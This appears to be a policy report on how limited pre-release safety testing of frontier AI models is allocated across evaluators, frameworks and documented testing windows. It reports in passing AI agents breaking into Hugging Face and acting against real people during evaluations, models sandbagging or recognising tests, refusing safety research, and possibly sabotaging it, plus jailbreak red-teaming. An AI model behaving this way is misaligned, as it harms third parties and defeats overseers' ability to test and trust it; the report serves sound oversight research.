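# Allocating scarce pre-release safety testing among AI models, safety staff and defenders

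## The shortage of safety testing before release

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. A tester may measure how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out by itself, how much it helps a non-expert with risky laboratory work, or how long a skilled attacker needs to get past its safety rules. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described a test of the last kind in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The search took them minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, roughly a 40-fold rise. Safeguards had improved, so testing them took more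 time from specialists, who are hard to find.

Government capacity to check AI systems independently has fallen behind the systems' abilities, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Releases also come close together. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On 22 September, it launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An outside body with one cyber team would have had to choose among the three models from 22 September or divide the team's time among them.

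Somebody therefore has to decide in what order evaluators should test models, how deeply, and which models can wait. Another question is whether defenders and safety-critical staff should come before other people. Defenders protect systems or the public from attack, and include security teams and software maintainers. Safety-critical staff are people whose absence would stop or weaken the testing, monitoring or securing of models.

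### Who tests, and what they can require

Developers' own teams are in the strongest position because their employer holds the model, sets the release date and decides who else may examine it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote what three developers promise about outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both commit to using external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to working with third parties "when available and feasible". Under OpenAI's wording, a shortage of evaluators is enough reason to go ahead without one.

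A third-party evaluator is a public or private body outside the developer that tests its models. The best-funded public one is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and has no direct regulatory powers. The limits of that arrangement became visible in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI the model, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by Mint's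 *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sits in the Commerce Department and is the main federal body that tests models before release. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to the centre. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before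 the Commerce Department blocked the model through export controls, but its results apparently had little influence on that decision. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments, and in November the Associated Press found that it was still publishing none. Outsiders therefore have little means of judging whether it tests the right models first.

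Private evaluators depend on invitations from developers. The best known are two non-profit organisations, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research. Most outside testing runs through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide whether to grant this access, which rarely lasts longer than a few weeks before launch. METR has twice gone beyond such testing. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with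 employee-like access, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can still restrict that access or drop the evaluations.

Developers now have some written duties that add to the demand for qualified outside evaluators and auditors. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish their approach to third-party assessment and to retain an outside auditor every year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories of a voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote do not entitle any particular evaluator to access to a particular model.

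### What is in short supply

Expert time is the most obvious constraint. The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI was so large that METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. On-site work also takes time from the developer's staff, who must supervise visitors and answer their questions, and it may slow or displace other work on both sides.

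The testing window is the calendar time from an evaluator's first access to a model until the evaluator's findings are due or the developer releases the model. With a short window, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators can use basic prompting and red-teaming to find obvious vulnerabilities. A longer window gives more assurance, but the developer must provide more oversight and may have to delay the release. The paper assumes that the number of outside staff stays the same however long the window is, so a longer window always means more expert hours. That holds for one model, but if an evaluator has several to test, longer windows overlap and the same people have to divide their time among the models.

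Computing power matters because testers often have to run a model on long tasks many times. The UK institute is well placed, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

Evaluators differ in how much access they get to a model, as well as when they get it. An evaluator who sees only final answers learns less than one who can also read the model's written reasoning, or who can test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

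Good tests are scarce too. Between 2023 and 2025 the success rate of AI systems on the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent to around 50 per cent, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Once nearly every new model passes a test, it can no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and the same experts who run the tests have to write a harder one.

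A difficult test can still produce misleading scores, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Models can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluation, a pattern known as sandbagging. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether an agent had booked the correct flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way would pass. Such errors affect the order of testing, because an evaluator who uses a quick first test to pick out the worrying models will put a sandbagging model at the back of the queue.

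Money can relieve some of these shortages by paying for staff, computers and, after a delay, new tests. It does not give testers more time before the developer's chosen release date or a right to access the model. In September 2026 the UK institute had far more money than its American counterpart but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

### Budgets, staff and recruitment

The AI Security Institute's website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The UK government allotted it £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget ($161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The US centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's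 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Press comparisons of the two bodies' budgets disagree, mainly because they count American funding differently. The Associated Press, in November 2026, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. Transformer, in July, gave the UK institute "almost six times" the funding. The Associated Press counts only the yearly allocation of $10 million. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre receives over two years, bringing this year's total to about $15 million. The UK institute's £66 million is about $89 million at the October exchange rate. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's figure, and 8.9 times $10 million, so "one-eighth" slightly overstates the American budget relative to the British, perhaps because of rounding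 or a different exchange rate.

Transformer's count is the better guide to what the centre can spend this year, but the lower figure is more useful for judging how many permanent posts it can afford, because the loan runs out. Neither ratio includes the additional £120 million. Its effect on the yearly comparison depends on how many years it has to cover.

A budget is a rough measure of testing capacity. The UK institute also funds research into safeguards and gives grants to outside teams, and the American centre also has duties in standards and in testing foreign models. Transformer puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times the American centre's, which is a smaller gap than the one between their budgets.

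At a House science committee hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government finds it hard to recruit people in general and harder still to recruit experts in testing and evaluation, who can easily earn more in private companies. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty", and said this required resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million. He had proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, reasoning that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

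Kratsios gave an official's account without a count of vacancies, but the competition from private employers that he described is easy to believe. Pay does not explain all of the centre's troubles. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. Even with much more funding, the centre would need time to build up a staff of experienced testers, and until then it has to choose which models to test with roughly the staff it has.

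### Queue priority and access priority

Queue priority means testing one model earlier than another. Suppose two models reach the UK institute in the same week, one with a marked jump in hacking ability and the other a cheaper version of a model already on sale. The more capable model has queue priority if the cyber team starts on it at once and leaves the cheaper one until the following month. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has similarly described the models it chooses as those that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

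Access priority means letting one group use a model before others. For example, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards, it restricted the model to approved organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Queue priority uses up testers' hours, and the people who lose out are those exposed to whichever model is tested later or less thoroughly. Access priority need not take any of testers' time, but it makes everyone outside the chosen group wait, and an early user may misuse the model or let it leak. Either kind of priority can exist without the other. An evaluator may test a model before all its rivals, and the developer may then release it to everyone on the same day. Approved partners, by contrast, received Mythos 5.1 although the UK institute had not been able to test it.

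Defenders' needs can be a reason both to test a model early and to release it to them early, with opposite effects on safety. If security teams need a model urgently, an evaluator has a reason to test it soon so that they receive a checked tool, but the developer also has a reason to hand it over before the tests are complete. Even if the case for early testing is accepted, early use needs a separate argument about what the security teams would do with the model and how much harm an undiscovered fault could cause.

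Developers often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Charnock and colleagues note that companies increasingly rely on their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and for parts of their own AI research. A test that ends just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from this internal use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

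## Written rules for choosing which models to test

An evaluator who cannot test every model needs a rule for leaving some out. The UK institute published one in February 2024, about three months after its launch, when it had some two dozen researchers and was still called the AI Safety Institute. Developers, the European Union and the US government have written rules of their own. Most of these rules determine whether a model needs a test, but not which of two qualifying models should be tested first.

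### The UK institute's criteria and tiers

The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models, so it chose among them by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities. It based this estimate on factors including the computing power used to train the model and how easily people were expected to be able to get it, both of which an evaluator can learn before testing. The institute called these factors proxies and said it intended to develop more rigorous estimates. It considered both openly released systems and those behind access controls.

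The argument for using compute comes from scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers spend more compute on training them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's review of its first year, says the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. The paper describes compute as one way to spot such systems in advance, but an imperfect one that could miss other systems that pose a risk.

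The same post describes a "pilot approach" with three tiers of testing, in which worrying or surprising results from quick tests trigger slower ones:

- Tier 1, "light", consists of automated tests across many areas. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Their accuracy is low, and they may not bring out the most that a model can do.
- Tier 2, "standard", follows when Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in capability over the best previous models in a domain of concern. Staff adapt their prompts and tools to the model, develop new attacks and may bring in some expert red-teamers. This takes one to two weeks.
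- Tier 3, "elevated", follows a significant jump in capability or concerning findings in Tier 2. It includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. This can take several weeks.

If "several" means at least three, running a model through all the tiers in sequence takes five to seven weeks or more. Outside evaluators rarely get that long before a launch. They can either start the expensive tests before the cheap ones show they are needed, or stop partway and report what they have.

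Whether a model moves up a tier depends on how it compares with earlier models, which makes sense if evaluators have already examined those models in depth. This works less well for a new model that equals the best earlier model but has much weaker safeguards. Its capability scores would show no increase, so on those scores alone it would stay in Tier 1, even though it might be easier to misuse. The institute described the tiers as a work in progress. It did not yet know how far results from one tier could substitute for those from a higher tier, or how often a lower-tier test would wrongly clear a model.

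No later published document seems to have replaced the criteria or the tiers. The institute's post also sketched a more sophisticated approach, in which models would be tested at several points in their life, whenever the risk might have risen. Its director more recently spoke of choosing models that represent industry-wide jumps in capability, which fits the older rule but adds no measurable criterion.

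Security now also limits what the AI Security Institute can test. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Such a pause is likely to delay testing of the models with the strongest hacking skills, which would be tested first under a risk-based rule.

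### Triggers in the developers' frameworks

Developers test their models under safety frameworks they write themselves. Early versions tied testing to compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework a sixfold one. Both also called for tests every three months, to catch gradual improvement from further training. All three companies have since moved towards triggers that depend on what a model can do or how people will use it.

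The latest full version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), notes that more frequent releases require "scalable evaluations", automated tests that staff can repeat for each new model. A score above a preset level can lead to a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. This arrangement resembles the UK tiers. At the deeper stage, OpenAI promises to use third parties "when available and feasible" for releases that it thinks warrant it.

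OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could create new ones. A system at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews those safeguards and may recommend further evaluation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

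In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence of Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. The company also began to monitor more of its development work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring requirement covers tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI thus defined the threshold by comparison with Sol, another of its models that it already knew, without giving a compute figure.

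By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment to employees, and another before external deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The first review can catch problems before staff start using the model for practical work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company offered this as an early guideline and said it was still working on a framework to codify it.

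These rules are hard to read as a single system. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023. There is no sign yet of a finished version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU Code, partly overlaps with the older framework.

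The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework centers on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches an alert threshold on an early-warning test, the company assesses more closely how near the model is to the critical level.

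Anthropic kept numerical triggers for longer. Its October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and similar methods. Version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain publicly how that model changes the latest report's analysis.

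Regular dates ensure that models are eventually scrutinised even if each improvement is small. Between dates, however, Anthropic's staff judge whether a new model is "significantly more capable", and Google DeepMind's staff judge whether improvements are "material". Both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding delay. The frameworks also give little help to an outside body deciding which of several companies' models to test first, because each company classifies only its own models, using its own levels.

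### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act still selects models first by training compute. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, counts as a model with systemic risk unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out how developers of such models can meet their duties. A developer that signs it carries out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and lighter evaluations at points it has defined along the way.

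The Code makes an allowance for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model that the developer knows well and whose risks it has already found acceptable. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

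This allowance can save many hours of expert time when a model is a small or cheaper version of one already on sale. It applies to one risk at a time, so a model may be exempt from further outside testing for biological risk and still need it for cyber risk. The lightweight benchmark is the weak point, because a sandbagging model, or one that has improved in a way the benchmark does not measure, could pass as similar to the reference model.

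The Code requires independent evaluation in addition to the developer's own testing, with two exceptions. One covers similarly safe or safer models. The other applies if a developer searches early and still cannot appoint a suitable evaluator. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, but that period is for finding an evaluator and does not guarantee any amount of testing time.

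The second exception allows a release when evaluators are scarce, much as OpenAI's "when available and feasible" does. Under the Code, though, the developer must show that it tried to find evaluators and must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That gives it some reason to look for evaluators early. If every developer calls for evaluators in the same month, the Code has no rule for deciding whose model the few qualified teams should test.

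### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. A model above the capability threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

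Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so nothing in the order prevents a developer from releasing a model without asking.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that receive the model early. Press reports often describe the period as coming before public release, which may happen later. The figure is a maximum, so a five-day review would be consistent with it.

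An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Thirty days is enough to run the UK's first two tiers in sequence, but a full third tier would have to overlap with them. The 90-day window would have left room for all three, but it would also have held back a finished model for up to three months.

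The Commerce Department, whose centre has been the main federal tester, is only consulted in setting up the process. BGR notes that the May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary among those consulted. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre does not appear to have published how it chooses among the models available to it.

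A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still confidential in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The government and the companies do not have to release the results of a review or disclose who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

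No later publication has been found. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model. Officials met the signatories of the separate White House accord on 3 December, and CNA's report of the meeting does not mention the June framework.

Some of the secrecy has a good reason. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, so the UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early knowledge of offensive and defensive cyber capabilities may be strategically valuable and something a government would want to keep private anyway. These arguments support hiding the benchmark's contents more than hiding what kinds of model the framework covers, since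 the UK institute published its selection criteria and kept only its test methods confidential.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while federal agencies still make the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from developers. The proposal would add some time and cost to each review, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

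Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet said that established developers have more resources and can handle a review more easily. He also expects participation to become an unofficial market requirement. If he is right, a small developer could lose customers for staying out of a process whose criteria it has never seen.

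### The rules compared

The table covers the main rule in each framework. Several of them also allow further testing at the discretion of the people in charge.

| Rule | What triggers a test | What exempts a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's criteria and tiers | High estimated risk, judged partly by training compute and expected accessibility; worrying results lead to deeper tests | No formal exemption; models with lower estimated risk may go untested | The institute, if the developer gives it access |
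| OpenAI's framework and later posts | A frontier release or a move to a new stage of use; high scores on automated tests can lead to a deep dive | No general exemption from internal review; outside testing depends on need and feasibility | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | First external release of a frontier model, or a materially more capable later version | Later versions without meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Google DeepMind |
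| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | A Risk Report every three to six months; a significantly more capable release in between | Releases that are not significantly more capable need no separate update to the report | Anthropic |
| EU Code of Practice | Plans to market a model with systemic risk, normally presumed above 10²⁵ operations | For outside testing: a similarly safe or safer model, or a failed search for evaluators | The developer, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office |
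| US order of June 2026 | A developer's request, followed by a classified cyber benchmark | Models below the threshold; any model whose developer stays out | The developer on taking part, the NSA director on whether a model is covered |

The UK rule is the only one in the table that ranks models from different companies by risk. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the bodies listed, but under the Code, the developer is the first to judge whether its model is similar enough to an earlier one.

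### What the proxies miss

The amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method known as distillation, and reproduce much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. A model that only designs proteins may also need far less compute than a general chatbot and still matter more for biological risk. The UK institute's 2024 document includes highly capable narrow models among the advanced systems of concern, but a queue sorted mainly by training compute would put many of them near the end.

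The threshold is also partly arbitrary. California's frontier AI law uses 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. Lowering the threshold sends more harmless models to testers, while raising it lets a larger number of dangerous models avoid testing. Compute is still useful for initial screening because developers can calculate it before training ends and cannot easily disguise a very large training run as a small one.

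Direct tests of capability avoid some of these errors, but they take time and detect only the capabilities they measure. The US benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biological knowledge but modest hacking skills might not qualify as a covered frontier model, although the government's other testing agreements might still apply to it. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration's national-security framing overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

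According to a Politico report that Semafor cites, the White House vetting would apply only to top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. That would save reviewers a lot of work, but it would exclude foreign models and cheap ones that many people use. A less capable model with millions of users and weak safeguards could do more harm than a stronger one with strict controls.

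Open weights should move a model forward in the queue. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Pre-release testing is therefore the last chance for a finding to keep the model from the public, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it after release. The UK criterion of accessibility captures part of this difference, but the institute did not publish how much accessibility counts relative to compute. An evaluator following the rule could reasonably test either a moderately capable open model or a stronger closed one first.

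The US order has no separate provision for open weights. Its sequence of government access, then trusted-partner access, then wider release fits a hosted model well. A developer that publishes weights can follow the same sequence until publication, after which access controls no longer work.

New tools can change a model's priority for testing after testers have finished with it. The AI Security Institute lists web search, links to other software, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and fine-tuning as changes that may justify another test. These changes may add little or no training compute. A chatbot that could only describe an attack may be able to carry out parts of it once it has a browser and a command line. Google DeepMind's trigger for later versions and the EU's comparison of tools and abilities can both cover such a change if the developer makes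 it.

Outsiders can raise a model's abilities too. The institute's examples are new agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and carry out longer tasks) and newly discovered ways around safeguards. Neither involves a new model release, so a rule tied to releases does not trigger a test. Anthropic's periodic reports could pick up the change a few months later. An evaluator with spare staff could retest old models whenever a powerful new tool appears, but each retest takes hours away from a model that nobody has examined yet.

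### Defenders and safety staff in the rules

None of these rules prioritizes tests by what defenders or safety-critical staff need, and no other published rule is known to do so. The US order comes closest to addressing defenders' needs. It provides for early access by trusted partners and directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These provisions concern who may use a model. Officials could decide to test the models that hospitals are waiting for first, but the order does not require it.

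The closest case for safety staff is OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured research environments while a significant number of other workloads remained on hold. This determined which internal work could restart first, but it did not rank models for testing.

The UK criteria may delay tests of models intended for defenders. A model available only to approved security teams is less accessible than one on general sale, so with equal compute its estimated risk is lower and its test less urgent. An evaluator who wanted those teams to get a tested model quickly would need an additional rule to prioritize the test.

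## What the published record shows about testing time

The EU Code calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, and the US framework allows up to 30 days of early access. The published testing periods for individual models are mostly much shorter. Since early 2025, outside evaluators have usually had between three working days and three weeks before a release.

### Documented testing windows

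Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing durations that developers and evaluators have made public. Chen drafted the list with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it, and he advises readers to check the original documents. His entries for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model. The rows marked "Chen" are based on his reading of other system cards and evaluators' reports.

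| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Chen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with first access four weeks before release | Chen |
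| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US centre | One week, with at least two to three days of red-teaming | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
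| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US centre | One week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | No duration given; first access 12 days before release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | Chen |

Testing times in the table rise and fall rather than declining steadily. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, about a week with each of two models in early 2025, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The UK institute had less than a week with one Anthropic model, eight days with the next, and three working days with the one after that. Testers seem to have had much longer with older models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, and red-teamers had about two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its launch. But these were individual experts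 probing a model at intervals, and nobody published how many hours they worked.

GPT-5 has the longest documented testing window among the recent models. On 10 July 2025, METR received a first checkpoint (a version of the model saved at some point in its training). It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There were 20 weekdays between first access and release, but only 16 before METR shared the preliminary results.

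Some of the figures measure different things. The UK institute tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on a Thursday. If those were calendar days, they included six weekdays, compared with three for Opus 4.6, so testing time fell by half rather than by almost two-thirds, the drop from eight to three. The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15, but neither quotation in Chen's list settles this.

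Access can also begin well before substantive testing does, or end before release. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, which Anthropic acknowledged was "fairly short notice". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* puts the evaluators' time with that model at less than a week in one place and one week in another. Evaluators also often test an early checkpoint, which may behave differently from the released model.

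The biggest gap in the record is the models with no published testing duration. Chen left all of them out of his table, though he notes that many did have outside evaluations. Their testing windows may have been longer or shorter than those in the table, so an average of the rows would be a poor guide to normal practice.

### The testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo was looking for misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims the developer did not intend, for example by deceiving users. Its preliminary tests found no egregious cases, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

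Apollo decided that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

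Apollo's statement mentions no deadline, so it does not establish that Anthropic refused to wait. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the 12 days between first access and launch. With more time, Apollo could have built the experiments it had in mind, but they might still have failed. Anthropic says that dealing with models that recognise evaluations is difficult, and that it wants to work on this with outside partners.

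In its three working days, the UK institute did reach findings on a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside a developer. It found no instances of sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26 per cent of interactions, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 4.5. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would notice.

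The two evaluators' findings on how often Opus 4.6 says it is being tested are hard to reconcile. Apollo reported that it did so often, whereas the institute found that it did so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at telling the institute's simulations from real use when asked directly. Shown two conversations, it picked out the evaluation 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. Different checkpoints or scenarios may explain the disagreement with Apollo. With more time, an evaluator could have checked this by running one set of scenarios on the other evaluator's checkpoint.

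In its week, the US centre ran the model on hundreds of cyber challenges, watched it assist human specialists with real tasks, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed source software. A separate one-week exercise covered biology. Short windows therefore suit evaluators who arrive with finished tests, unlike Apollo, which needed to invent new ones.

Anthropic's own staff were short of time as well. They used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, which could in principle let a misaligned model influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was insignificant for this model but expects the problem to grow. Anthropic also ran its slowest studies, such as expert red-teaming, on an earlier version because they would have taken too long on the final one. Automated tests suggested that the two versions had comparable abilities.

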